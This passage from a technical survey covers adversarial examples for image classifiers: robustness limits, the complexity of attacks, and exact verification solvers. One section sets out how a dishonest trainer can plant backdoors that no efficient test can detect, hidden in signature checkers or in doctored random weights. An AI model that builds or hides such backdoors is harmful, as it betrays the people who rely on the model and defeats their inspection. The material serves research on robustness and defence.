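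The best classifier and the best plan form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In the Gaussian example with a budget of 0.5, the equilibrium is the threshold at 0 and the two shifts of 0.5.

A defender with only a short list of classifiers may need to randomize to reach an equilibrium. In an example from Meunier and colleagues, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and 1, and choosing between two classifiers with a fair coin lowered the error rate from 100% to 75%. With the example's attack budget of 1, the attacker can move any two points from opposite classes to the same place, so R\*, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve under attack, is 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this, so randomizing helped only because the defender could not choose that classifier.

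### What robustness costs in accuracy

In the Gaussian example, the threshold at 0 is best both without an attack and under attacks with a budget of up to 2. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best classifier under attack can differ from the best one without an attack when the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the data. Suppose horses have a mean of 1.5 on one strong feature and 0.1 on each of 100 weak features, deer have the opposite means, and all features are independent with variance 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can shift the mean of every weak feature to 0, so that these features no longer distinguish the classes, but can lower the horses' mean on the strong feature only to 1.4.

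| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all features by their means | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Uses the strong feature only | 6.7% | 8.1% |

The first classifier is the best possible without an attack, and the second is the best possible under attack. The weak features carry information about the class, so a defender who ignores them loses accuracy on unaltered pictures.

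Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how fast this kind of added risk grows over a broad class of distributions. They define a classifier's excess adversarial risk as the amount by which its adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes error. For every classifier, this excess is at most the sum of its excess error without an attack and its boundary susceptibility, and at least half that sum. Boundary susceptibility is the share of inputs whose prediction a permitted change can flip.

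Two numbers then determine how R\*(ε) − R\*(0) shrinks with the ℓ2 budget in the worst case. The exponent β measures how smoothly the class probability varies in its least smooth direction. The exponent α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are: the share whose class probability is within t of ½ is at most proportional to t^α. If αβ < 1, the cost is of the order of

ε^(β(1+α)/(1+β))

If αβ > 1, the penalty is proportional to ε. With β = 1 and α = ½, the exponent of ε is 0.75, so making the perturbation budget 100 times smaller reduces the penalty only about 32-fold. More data cannot remove this penalty, because it remains even when the defender knows the distribution exactly.

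Distributions that force a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness have many narrow stretches on which the more probable class switches. On each stretch, a classifier can change its prediction to match, which leaves nearby inputs open to attack, or keep its prediction and misclassify some unperturbed inputs.

The same choice creates a conflict for classifiers trained on n samples. For one-dimensional inputs with β = 1, α = ½ and a budget of n^(−1/2), the best achievable excess adversarial risk is of order n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best rate for ordinary risk, its excess adversarial risk rises to order n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, this is an increase by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 at a million samples.

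### Calculations on image datasets

The formula uses only distances between images, so it can be applied directly to a dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed all four million ℓ2 distances between images in different classes. They gave each pair within 2ε a weight of zero and found the matching with the lowest total weight. They then compared the resulting limit with the error of adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack on the same data.

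| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy of the network | ℓ2 budget beyond which robust training failed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 3 and 7 | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | dresses and sneakers | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | cats and horses | 97% | 1.5 |

The networks' error was above the limit even where training converged, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. PGD may miss adversarial examples, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. Robust training failed earliest on CIFAR-10, even though an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 budget there than on the other datasets to make the two classes indistinguishable and force an error rate of 50%.

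The computed limit is often exactly zero at the budgets in common use. Pydi and Jog found a limit of 0 for CIFAR-10 cats versus dogs at ℓ∞ budgets up to 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, a cat and a dog form a free pair only if their images differ by at most 16 steps in each of 3,072 colour values, which is almost never true of two separate photographs.

A limit of zero means that some classifier is perfectly robust on the sampled pictures, such as one that memorizes them and gives any input the label of the nearest one. It does not show that some classifier is robust on new pictures. Suppose the Gaussian example has 3,072 features, each with variance 1, and the means are still 4 apart. A random deer and a random horse are then about 78 apart, because small differences accumulate over thousands of features. A sample of 2,000 pictures per class would have no free pairs even at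 a budget of 30, so the computed limit would be 0, although the true R\* reaches 50% at a budget of 2.

A limit computed from a sample is, on average, no higher than the true R\*, because fitting a sample is easier than fitting the whole distribution. A larger sample reduces this error only slowly because, as Dohmatob points out, the number of pictures needed grows exponentially with the dimension. He describes this as no free lunch for the attacker, who would need the same samples to compute the best plan.

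Pydi and Jog tried to fill the gaps between pictures by replacing each one with a Gaussian cloud. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the limit for cats and dogs from 0 to 25%. But the standard deviation of the added noise was half the average distance between pictures of the two classes. For two clouds that far apart, the Gaussian formula gives an error of Q(1) = 15.9% with no attack. Much of the 25% therefore comes from the noise, so the result is weak evidence about real photographs.

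### More than two classes

With three or more classes, pairs are no longer enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), who extend the calculation to any number of classes, consider every group of pictures from different classes that the attacker can move to one common point. For each picture v, let q(v) be the probability that the classifier gets it right under the worst permitted change. At the common point, the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the values of q in such a group can add up to at most 1. The defender's problem is then a linear program:

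maximise the average of q(v), subject to q(v) ≥ 0 and the sum of q over each such group ≤ 1

R\* is one minus the maximum. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value, and here the dual gives the best randomized attack. So on any finite dataset, a best attack and a best classifier both exist, as long as the classifier can randomize its answers.

That proviso matters with three classes. Suppose pictures of a deer, a horse and a dog are equally common, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one picture, so its adversarial risk is 2/3. A randomized classifier can lower the risk to 1/2 by flipping a coin between the two possible classes for any image that two of the pictures can be turned into. The attacker does best by choosing at random between the two such images available for each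 picture. If the attacker can make all three identical, the risk is 2/3 even with randomization. With two classes, the best deterministic classifier always does as well as the best randomized one.

Dai and colleagues solved the program for 1,000 pictures each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 budget where the optimal error was close to 0, the error of an adversarially trained network did not fall much below 60%. This error was measured on the training pictures, so the network had not fit even those robustly.

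The full program for all ten classes was too large to solve, but upper and lower bounds on its value nearly coincided at small budgets. Groups of three or more pictures had little influence at those budgets. At a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, including 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four left the lower bound unchanged. The best certified classifier found for CIFAR-10 had an error of 60% at a budget of 1, while the optimal error on the training set at that budget was 0.

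### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several groups have argued that they are, at least in high dimensions. Dohmatob counts *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, among the works that use a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality for this purpose. The argument has three premises:

1. The pictures of a class are concentrated: if a region has more than a negligible share of them, nearly all the others lie a short distance from it.
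2. The classifier gets a non-negligible share of the class wrong.
3. The attacker's budget is at least as large as that short distance.

It follows that nearly every picture in the class has an adversarial example, whatever the shape of the error region.

We can calculate the distance for a Gaussian class. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values and the classifier gets 1% of the class wrong. By the isoperimetric inequality, the error region that helps the attacker least is a half-space, which in this case starts 2.33 from the centre. Expanding it by 2.33 covers 50% of the class, and expanding it by 4.65 covers 99%. Such a picture typically has length √3072 ≈ 55, so a change of about 8% of that length is enough to make the classifier get nearly every picture wrong. Pydi and Jog cite similar results for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube.

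Natural images may not satisfy the first premise. Suppose each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the values were independent, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would amount to two standard deviations, and an error rate of 1% would rise to at least 37%. If all 3,072 values instead rose and fell together, the standard deviation along that common direction would be 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, and the same budget would guarantee the attacker an error rate of only 1.1%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so real images fall between these extremes, and the guaranteed error rate depends heavily on how strong the correlation is.

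The second premise fails for a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered pictures. Dohmatob gives a bound that doesn't need this premise. Suppose at most 5% of each class lies farther than t from the class's centre, and the two centres are D apart. With a budget of t + D/2, any deer and horse within t of their centres form a free pair. At most 10% of pairs are not free, so R\* is at least 45% for every classifier.

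This requires a much larger budget. For 3,072 independent normal values under ℓ∞, his tail estimate gives t = 4.84 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, that is 1.21, which is more than the full range of a pixel. The usual budget is 8/255 ≈ 0.03.

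## How hard the best attack is to compute

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, the best attack on a CIFAR-10 picture is one of at most 17³⁰⁷² images, far too many to try one by one. Complexity theorists study whether a fundamentally faster search exists. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.

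The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a stored picture has an adversarial example is in NP, because a proposed example is easy to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The standard assumption is that P and NP differ.

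### Turning a formula into a network

3SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) used 3SAT to argue that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the proof, and Marro and Lombardi showed that the result holds for adversarial attacks in particular.

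A formula with two clauses is enough to show the translation:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)

The network below follows a construction in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). It takes three numbers between 0 and 1 as input: a, b and c. A number above ½ stands for "true" and any other number for "false".

1. The network gives "A" the value 2(a − ½) and "not A" the value 2(½ − a), replacing anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. It treats B and C in the same way. Two ReLUs are enough for each value, as in 2 ReLU(a − ½) − 2 ReLU(a − 1).
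2. For each clause, it adds up the three values and caps the total at 1.
3. It adds the two clause scores and predicts horse if the sum is above 1.5, and deer otherwise.

As in Marro and Lombardi's proof, the attacker starts at (½, ½, ½) with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ and can therefore reach every possible input.

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
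| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | deer |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | deer |
| (0.75, 0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | deer |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | horse |

The last row is an adversarial example, and it corresponds to a solution of the formula in which A and C are true and B is false. In-between numbers don't help the attacker. If an input stands for values that make a clause false, all three parts of that clause are 0, so the clause scores 0 and the sum is at most 1. Every adversarial example therefore yields a solution, and vice versa. For a formula with m clauses, the threshold is m − ½ and the rest of the construction stays the same.

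Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Computing an exact minimum-norm attack is at least as hard, because comparing the distance to the boundary with the budget shows whether an adversarial example exists. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the more general problem, in which linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs, stays NP-hard even for simple networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if the weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. Finding a nearly optimal attack is also hard in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating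 the highest output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

An attacker can find the best input to a ReLU network by brute force. The network is linear on any region where the same ReLUs are active, so the attacker can go through the regions one at a time and use linear programming to find the best input in each quickly. With d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). One hidden layer of 100 ReLUs creates at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that this enumeration is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time.

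### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness is about the hardest cases. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and training on photographs may never produce similar ones. An efficient attack could find an adversarial example for every picture and every image classifier in use, and still fail on some of the networks built from formulas. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a particular failed attack missed an existing adversarial example.

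Results for random networks show how much a typical case can differ from the worst case. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), earlier work proved that random ReLU networks of constant depth, with layers that get narrower, have adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is essentially as near as possible, and gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds them. For an image with 3,072 inputs, the distance would be about 2% of ‖x‖. Trained networks are neither random nor built from formulas, so neither kind of result establishes how hard they are to attack.

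*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases stay hard under a little random noise in the weights, so their difficulty does not depend on fragile coincidences among the weights' values. The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their m clauses false under every choice of values. It translates them into networks whose highest output is at least m/60 above the safety threshold if the formula has a solution and at least m/60 below it otherwise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for 64 clauses. An exact algorithm that was fast on average over the noise, whatever the original network, would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in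 NP. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The evidence on those comes from experiments, such as Marro and Lombardi's comparison of common attacks with exact distances on small networks.

### Classifiers and data that allow efficient attacks

For some restricted problems, efficient attacks come with a guarantee, though the guarantee is often weaker than exactness.

- **Linear classifiers.** The formula based on the dual norm gives the smallest change directly.
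- **Small ReLU networks.** Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is in P if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive units. Enumerating regions is also efficient if both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed.
- **Degree-2 polynomial thresholds.** These classifiers predict from the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, give an efficient algorithm that either finds an adversarial example within γ times the ℓ∞ budget or proves that none exists within the budget itself. The factor γ grows like √(log n), which is about 2.8 for 3,072 inputs, before an unspecified constant. If γ were 3 and the budget 8 steps, the algorithm might return an example 20 steps away, which would leave open whether one exists within 8.
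- **Product distributions.** In these, all the values of an input are independent of one another. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider classifiers that already get a constant share of such inputs wrong. Their attack runs in polynomial time, needs only black-box access, and makes the classifier err on nearly every input by changing on the order of √n of its n values. For n = 3,072, √n is about 55.

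The attack on product distributions is an efficient version of the kind of concentration argument that others had used to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. It does not find the smallest change to each input or succeed on every input that has an adversarial example, so Marro and Lombardi overstate the result when they describe the attack as exact. It also measures changes by the number of altered values, so an altered value may change by any amount. Product distributions treat input values as independent, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

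### Attacking is easier than training a robust network

An attacker has to find one change to the input that fools the classifier, while a defender has to find weights for which no such change exists. Even checking whether given weights meet this condition is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding them is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to be robust on only one input. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an NP procedure could solve if it could also call a one-step solver for NP problems. Complexity theorists generally expect it to be strictly harder than NP.

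The proof again uses formulas, but now the defender sets some of the variables and the attacker sets the rest. An example is the formula (θ or x) and (θ or not x), where θ is a weight that must be 0 or 1 and x is part of the input. If θ is 1, the formula is true for every x and the attacker wins. If θ is 0, x would have to be both true and false, so the attacker fails and the network is robust. With many variables of each kind, the defender may have to search through exponentially many settings and solve a hard problem for each.

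The proof has to restrict the weights to 0 and 1, because a defender who could set every weight freely could make the network perfectly robust by having it predict the same class for every input.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers break new defenses so regularly. It may well contribute, but the theorem compares only the worst cases of the two problems. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the original evaluations used weak attacks.

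The asymmetry disappears if the defense runs when the classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack with budget ε on every input. If the attack succeeds, Counter-Attack flags the input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise it returns the classifier's prediction.

This blocks every attack within the budget because distance is symmetric. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different prediction, then x is also within ε of x′, so Counter-Attack flags x′. In the earlier example, where the classifier predicts deer for numbers up to 1 and horse above 1, setting ε to 0.3 means that Counter-Attack flags everything within 0.3 of the boundary. A deer at 0.6 still gets an answer, but an attacker must now move it by more than 0.7, instead of 0.4, to get it classified as a horse.

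To beat Counter-Attack with a larger budget, an attacker has to find a misclassified input with no differently classified input within ε of it. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, whereas running the defense is only NP-hard, so the defender now has the easier task, though again only in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

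Counter-Attack also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every prediction, and it flags inputs near the boundary even if nobody has altered them. With a budget of 8/255, it would flag at least 43% of the unaltered test pictures for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, because the classifier got that share of the pictures right before AutoAttack altered them and wrong afterward. An attacker who only wants the system to reject a picture would often succeed. Replacing the exact attack with a heuristic makes the defense faster, but an unflagged input may then be unsafe.

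### Universal search

A general theorem about search problems gives a more positive result. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) recounts that Leonid Levin published the theorem in the paper that introduced his version of NP-completeness, which he developed independently of Stephen Cook. Levin's universal search applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, including finding an adversarial example within a fixed budget.

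The method runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter programs more time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version in which phase i runs every program shorter than i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps. Each program receives the classifier, the picture and the budget. The search checks every changed picture that a program outputs and stops at the first adversarial example.

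Suppose a 3-bit program can find and check an adversarial example in 100 steps. Universal search runs it for up to 64 steps in phase 9 and up to 128 in phase 10, so the search ends in phase 10 at the latest. If no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, and the ten phases together take at most 2,046. In general, if an l-bit program needs t steps, universal search needs fewer than 4 · 2^l · t steps.

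The factor 4 · 2^l depends on the length of the rival program but not on the classifier or the picture. Up to this constant, universal search is as fast as any attack, including those not yet invented. If P equals NP, it already finds adversarial examples efficiently wherever they exist.

The constant factor makes the method useless in practice. A one-kilobyte attack program has about 8,000 bits, so the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. For programs longer than about 1.6 kilobytes, the bound on running time is worse than the time needed to try all 17³⁰⁷² images.

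Universal search also doesn't settle which efficient attack is best, because two attacks can both be optimal up to a constant factor even if one is a million times faster. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, notes that this notion of optimality ignores constant factors. He asks whether a complete search problem has any algorithm that nobody can make ten times faster, even on an infinite subset of cases. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* cites Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some computing problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless sequence of ever faster ones. The paper also gives a method that is at most five times slower than the fastest algorithm with a provable time bound, apart from a very large fixed start-up time.

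Universal search also never proves that a picture has no adversarial example. If there is none, the search runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether it will still find one. For the same reason, it does not solve the minimum-norm problem, which requires checking not only that a change causes an error, which is easy, but also that no smaller change does, which is coNP-hard.

### Attackers with limited computation

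A classifier that has adversarial examples could still be safe in practice if they are too hard to find. Most encryption relies on the same idea, since an attacker with unlimited time could break it by trying every key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that is robust only against efficient attackers.

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures. A signature is a short code that the owner of a secret key can compute for any message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message. Garg and colleagues start with a vulnerable classifier, attach a signature to every input, and have the new classifier reject any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters an input therefore has to forge a signature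 for the altered version. An efficient attacker can do almost nothing, but one with unlimited time can try every possible signature, so against that attacker the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

Each input includes its own public key, which keeps the secret key out of the learning problem. The public key is stored in an error-correcting code so that a small change to the input cannot replace it. In a second construction, the classifier must choose between two labels and cannot reject inputs. Its error rate is almost zero against efficient attackers and about 50% against attackers with unlimited computation.

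This protection comes from authenticating the data, so it works only if a trusted source signs every picture. It would also reject harmless changes such as image compression. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect ordinary image classifiers, but they prove that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires some problems in NP to be hard on average, a stronger assumption than that P and NP differ.

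### Attackers with few queries

A black-box attacker with unlimited computing power may still lack information about the classifier. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries an attacker needs to cause half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker making the queries must succeed with probability at least 99% over the random choice of training data. It knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm but not the training set, and each query returns only a predicted class.

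Their lower bound comes from counting the rules for changing inputs that an attacker could end up with. With two classes, q queries have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, so they can lead to at most 2^q rules. If each rule works against at most one in a thousand of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs at least 990 rules, and therefore at least 10 queries, to cover 99% of them. Learning algorithms whose decision boundaries vary more from one training set to the next are harder to attack in this sense.

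Głuch and Urbanke apply the bound to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The two classes in their example lie on parallel lines, and errors occur where the training points happen to be sparse. Knowing the boundary in one place reveals almost nothing about distant places, so an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set to come close to the maximum damage. For a type of quadratic network trained to separate two concentric spheres, the bound on queries is proportional to the number of input dimensions. If the same held for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, it would offer little protection, because Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on one picture.

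### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains a classifier can plant adversarial examples in it that only they can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company can tell any customer how to change a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

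Their first construction works for any classifier and also uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a checker that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the prediction if the signature is valid. In a picture, the signature could occupy the lowest bits of some colour values, so inserting it changes each of those values by at most one step out of 255. Ordinary pictures practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before on them. The trainer, who has the secret key, can insert a valid signature into any picture.

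Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if it can read all the weights. Suppose the original classifier had 87% clean accuracy and no adversarial examples within the budget. The best attack would reduce the backdoored version's accuracy to zero, but every efficient attack without the key would leave it at 87%, which is the largest possible gap between the two.

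Someone who inspects the weights may still notice the signature checker, even if they cannot use it. The second construction removes this clue for a simple type of network that has one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The trainer follows the normal procedure and uses the normal data, but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Under a standard assumption about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network.

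With this backdoor, the trainer adds the same secret change to every input, so a single example reveals it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. So the second construction shows that a backdoor can escape detection, but only the first shows that adversarial examples can be impossible for any efficient attacker to find.

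Bogdanov and colleagues build backdoors for deeper networks that even an observer with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling from honestly trained ones. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and anyone with the backdoor key can change any input into a different one with almost the same output. Finding such pairs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The danger here is that the output changes too little, whereas in an evasion attack it changes too much. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this type, but nobody has a key for finding them.

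Wurm studies backdoors with a trigger, a fixed pattern that has the same effect on every input. He proves that deciding whether a network has such a trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the pattern's values come from a finite list. A tester therefore could not replace the search for triggers with a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks, unless Σ₂ᴾ is easier than complexity theorists expect. This is a worst-case result, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues show that particular backdoors escape every efficient detector.

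A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can build any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They propose averaging the classifier's output over many noisy copies of each input, so that a change much smaller than the noise has little effect. The defender has to know roughly how large the changes that trigger the backdoor are. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

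## Exact solvers and certificates

No efficient algorithm finds the best attack on every network unless P equals NP. A solver can still find it in seconds for many small networks. For larger ones, a certificate can at least give an upper bound on how well the best attack could do.

### One ReLU as linear constraints

A mixed-integer program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network already fits this form, because each unit first computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. The exception is the ReLU itself, which outputs h = max(z, 0).

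Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handle this with one extra variable, a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose that the permitted changes keep z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then the ReLU is equivalent to

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

With l = −1 and u = 3, if a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and the second constraint then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z.

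A unit is stable if no permitted change to the input can flip the sign of its sum, z. It always outputs 0 or always outputs z, so the solver needs no extra variable for it. To find the stable units, Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits on z by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contributions for the lower limit and the largest for the upper. They run a slower linear program only when those limits do not determine the sign.

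For a fixed budget, the solver can then search for any input that satisfies all the constraints and gives a wrong class the highest score. For a minimum-norm attack, it also minimizes the size of the change.

### Branch and bound

A network with one input and two hidden units can show how the solver works. The input x starts at 0 and the budget is 2, so the attacker can choose any x from −2 to 2. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and the margin, the deer score minus the horse score, is 1.2 + h₁ − h₂. At x = 0 the margin is 0.2, so the network predicts deer. An adversarial example exists if the margin is below zero for some x in this range.

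The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into a linear program. h₂ can then be as high as ¾(x + 2), which is 1.5 at x = 0, although the real unit outputs 1 there. The lowest margin in the relaxed problem is therefore 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.3. No real input produces that margin, so it doesn't show whether an attack exists.

The solver then splits the problem according to whether the second unit is active:

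- If it is inactive, x is at most −1. Both units output 0 and the margin is 1.2.
- If it is active, h₂ equals x + 1 and the margin is 0.2 + h₁ − x. Since h₁ is never less than x, the margin is at least 0.2.

Both bounds are positive, so no permitted change causes an error. The proof took three linear programs, and the solver never had to split on the first unit.

At each step of branch and bound, the solver discards any branch whose relaxed margin is positive, stops if it finds a real adversarial example, and otherwise splits on another unstable unit. When it looks for the smallest change, it discards any branch that cannot improve on the smallest one found so far. Each split fixes one unit, so the search must end, but k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

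In practice the number of cases can be far smaller. One of Tjeng and colleagues' classifiers for the handwritten digits of MNIST had 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 per picture were unstable at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On average, the solver examined two branches and took 3.5 seconds per picture. When the researchers computed the limits on each ReLU without using the attacker's budget, the averages rose to 650 branches and 58 seconds. Training also affects solving time. A network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead of for certification, had 546 unstable ReLUs per picture and took 136 seconds.

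### How close ordinary attacks come

Exact solvers make it possible to count the adversarial examples that a heuristic attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their solver on four networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different perturbation budget. The solver gave an exact answer for every test image.

| ℓ∞ budget (pixels from 0 to 1) | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Error under the best attack |
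|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a budget of 0.4, the best attack breaks 22.85% of the pictures in addition to those the network already gets wrong. PGD missed 43% of these additional pictures, compared with 11% at a budget of 0.1. The misses were concentrated among pictures whose boundary distance was just below the budget.

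Marro and Lombardi measured distances to adversarial examples instead of error rates, and used several attacks instead of one. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. For each of roughly 2,300 test images per dataset, they ran seven attacks, including PGD, the fast gradient sign method and random noise, and kept the smallest adversarial change found. They then computed the true minimum with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' solver.

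| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true ℓ∞ distance | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Pictures with an excess below 1/255 | 79.81% | 98.40% |
| Cases left out because the solver did not prove an optimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

The excess was also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the heuristic distances explained over 99% of the variation in the true distances. The result also held with faster attack settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer and gave an average excess of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

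The cases in the last row weaken the study because they are unlikely to be typical. A solver tends to run out of time when many units are unstable and the relaxed problem approximates the real one poorly. Heuristic attacks may also do worse on these pictures, which would make the averages too low. For example, if the excess on the missing CIFAR-10 cases were 20%, the overall average would be 5.1% instead of 2.2%. Marro and Lombardi also dropped the few pictures on which the solver crashed for any network.

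The networks were also weak classifiers. Even with standard training, the CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of at most 56%. Nobody has comparable measurements for large, accurate networks, because the exact solver does not finish on them.

Overestimating distances slightly has little effect at a fixed budget. An attack that overestimates every distance by 4% fails at a budget of 8 steps only on pictures with a true distance between 7.7 and 8. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding about where PGD fails. The much higher miss rate they report at 0.4 comes from a single attack on networks trained for certification, so it does not contradict the small average excess for seven attacks.

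Marro and Lombardi know of only one earlier test of this kind. In 2017, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill checked how close the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based minimum-norm attack, came to the optimum on 90 MNIST images and a network with about 20,000 parameters.

### Bound propagation

A verifier can certify a picture without finding the best attack, by proving that the true class's margin over every other class stays positive under every allowed perturbation. Any valid lower bound above zero proves this. Verifiers that compute only a lower bound are incomplete, because they may fail to certify a robust picture. Branch and bound is complete, because it settles every case given enough time.

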